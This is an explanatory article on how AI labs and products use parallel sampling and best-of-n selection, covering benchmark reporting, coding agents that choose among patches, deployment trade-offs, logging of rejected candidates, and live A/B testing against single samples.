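Frontier laboratories use parallel samples for some of their published results, but "parallel" covers several methods. In best-of-n, a system uses a scoring model to pick one finished answer. Other methods take a vote, merge several attempts into a new answer, or divide a task among agents.

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using a learned scoring model and as much computation as 256 independent samples. Accuracy with the scoring model kept improving after majority voting had levelled off. According to the post, parallel sampling was not available in the deployed model, so customers couldn't use the research setup that produced this score.

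Second-hand accounts can miss such differences. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news article on the same release, compared the 84.8% with the 84.6% for xAI's Grok 3 beta, which had used a majority vote over 64 attempts. The article said Anthropic had also used a majority vote, but Anthropic attributed the score to its scoring model. Because the two scores were produced with different selection methods and sample counts, they can't show which model was better.

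OpenAI published results for its o1 model with both voting and reranking in 2024. According to *Reasoning & test-time compute*, o1 scored 74% on a mathematics competition with one sample, 83% with a vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a system reranked 1,000 samples. Part of the gain from 83% to 93% may come from the extra samples rather than from reranking.

The evidence is weaker for the premium modes that followed. At their 2025 launches, OpenAI described GPT-5 Pro, Google described Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI described Grok 4 Heavy as working on a problem in parallel. That description fits best-of-n, voting and merging equally well. Google also mentioned combining ideas, which suggests that Deep Think does something other than pick one finished answer. Any claim that a reward model chooses the output of these products is an inference.

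In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a take-home exam with a two-hour limit. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* explains that Anthropic gives this exam to engineers who apply for jobs. VentureBeat reported that the model beat every human candidate when a system made several attempts and selected the best, but it didn't identify the selector. The result would measure coverage if the selector had access to the exam's marking scheme, and best-of-n performance if it didn't.

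According to the newsletter Natural 20, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported in 2026 that a main agent working with subagents scored 93.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and beat every single-agent version. Subagents usually divide up one task, so the result is evidence for delegation rather than for best-of-n selection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, describes an effort setting that lets customers trade performance against cost. A model can apply more effort by thinking longer on a single attempt, so the setting isn't evidence of best-of-n either.

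These sources show that laboratories have used learned selection to raise benchmark scores, but not that an ordinary reply from a frontier chatbot is chosen from several candidates.

### Coding agents that choose among patches

Selection is best documented for coding agents, which edit a software project and return a *patch*, a set of changes meant to fix a reported issue. Most published results use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues that was the standard benchmark in 2025. A patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which the agent can't use to choose among candidate patches.

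A coding system can filter candidate patches with the project's existing *regression tests*, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that worked before. Suppose an agent fixes an issue in 60% of its attempts, and the regression tests reject half of the bad patches and none of the good ones. A random choice among the remaining patches is then right 75% of the time. But a patch that changes nothing also passes every regression test, so a second stage has to judge whether the remaining patches fix the issue.

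Anthropic described such a two-stage method when it announced Claude 4 in 2025. The system made several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible regression tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Anthropic used the same procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. Neither announcement includes the value of n or details of how Anthropic trained the scoring model.

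OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes its scorer in more detail. The team ran this coding agent on training issues, checked the outcomes with unit tests and trained a *critic* to predict success from the record of an attempt. They used temporal difference learning, which trains the prediction at each step towards the prediction at the next, so the final result gradually affects the scores of earlier steps. They found the critic more effective than prompting an existing model to choose an attempt.

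| System | Selection | One attempt | With selection | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Regression tests, then scoring model, n undisclosed | 72.5% | 79.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The same | 72.7% | 80.2% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same | 77.2% | 82.0% | 21% |
| OpenHands | Trained critic, n = 5 | 60.6% | 66.4% | 15% |

Gains of five to eight points are large for a test on which competing models differed by one or two. But they don't isolate the scoring model's effect, because Anthropic's higher figures come from a more complex setup and the company doesn't report what the regression tests would have achieved alone. Anyone comparing models from different companies should use the single-attempt column, or check that both sides selected in the same way.

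CodeMonkeys, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, combines the stages differently. It generates ten patches for each issue, and the model also writes tests. Another run of the model then picks one of the three patches that pass the most tests. The system resolved 57.4% of issues for about $2,300, or $4.60 per issue. The model's tests can catch a patch that changes nothing, but a model that has misunderstood the issue may write a wrong patch and a wrong test that the patch passes.

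Trae, which makes a coding tool, samples patches from three companies' models to get more variety. One agent then filters them with regression tests, and another selects from the patches that pass.

Builder Daily's *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* summarises an April 2026 method by Kim, Yang and Niu that turns each long attempt into a short account of its hypotheses, progress and failures. The system compares these accounts in a voting tournament and also uses them to write improved attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified. This gain is about the same size as those in the table, but it is not a best-of-n result because the final patch may build on several earlier ones.

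### Where selection fits in a product

Best-of-n is easiest to run when users don't watch the text being generated. A coding agent, for example, works in the background, and its user expects a finished patch. Nextdoor generates and scores email subject lines once per post, stores the highest-scoring one and sends it to about 600 people. Even 16 candidates per post would average less than 0.03 generations per email.

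Best-of-n is harder to use in chat, because the product can't stream a reply until scoring ends. Short replies and a small n keep the wait tolerable, as they do at Chai. For longer answers, a product can limit best-of-n to requests where the user asks for extra effort, or use a stopping rule that responds to the measured delay, like the one Jacobson and colleagues propose.

Four candidates are a sensible starting point for chat, since they give more than half of the expected score gain from 16. A larger n should have to show a benefit in a live test before it is adopted, because Nextdoor's offline scores indicated an improvement that didn't appear in users' behaviour.

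The system also needs a plan for failed calls. Nextdoor retries requests to ChatGPT at growing intervals, then uses the post's opening words if they keep failing. It also cuts lines that are too long, because ChatGPT often exceeded the ten-word limit in its prompt. Such edits should happen before scoring, so that the reward model scores the text users will see.

### Logs and changing preferences

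Rejected candidates are worth storing with their scores, the model versions and the sampling settings. Developers can then rescore old candidates with a new reward model and see how often it would choose differently before they deploy it. They can also check whether candidates are becoming more alike and how often the top scores nearly tie. But these logs contain n times as much text, some of it harmful or personal material that the system rejected, so they need strict access rules and a deletion date.

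Logs don't include users' reactions to candidates they never saw. If a reward model wrongly gives low scores to brief replies, users seldom receive one, and retraining on their reactions won't correct the mistake. Returning a random candidate for a small share of requests fixes this. If selection improves a metric by 10%, returning random candidates for 2% of requests reduces that gain to about 9.8%. Random candidates should still pass any safety filter.

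Nextdoor has a version of this safeguard. One group of users always receives the old subject lines and another always receives ChatGPT's, so the company can check the reward model every day against clicks that the model's selections haven't influenced. It retrains the model when accuracy drops by more than 10%. That threshold looks too loose, because a relative drop of 10% would take accuracy from 67% to 60%, about what the company would get by always using the old line. With 1,000 labelled posts a day, the accuracy estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the company could detect a smaller drop if it lasted several days.

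Retraining on engagement can also make the problem worse. If users start clicking on alarming subject lines more often, a reward model retrained on those clicks will select more of them. Each new version therefore needs the same checks as the first, including having people read the answers it selects that the previous version did not.

### Live tests against a single sample

The natural comparison is between users who receive the best of n samples and users who receive one sample from the same reference model. Adding a third group, which receives one sample after an artificial delay as long as that of best-of-n, separates the benefit of selection from the effect of waiting. Chai measured the effect of delay this way, but in a separate test.

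The test should assign users rather than individual messages to groups and run long enough to detect an effect on retention, because that effect builds up over many replies. Keeping a small group on single samples after launch shows whether selection still helps when the reference model improves.

If half of all users are active each week, an A/B test needs about a million users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4% relative rise in that share, the size of Nextdoor's gain. Nextdoor has around 85 million users, enough for such a test. A company too small for this would do better to have people compare the two systems' answers blind, because a few hundred comparisons are enough to clearly detect a 60% win rate.
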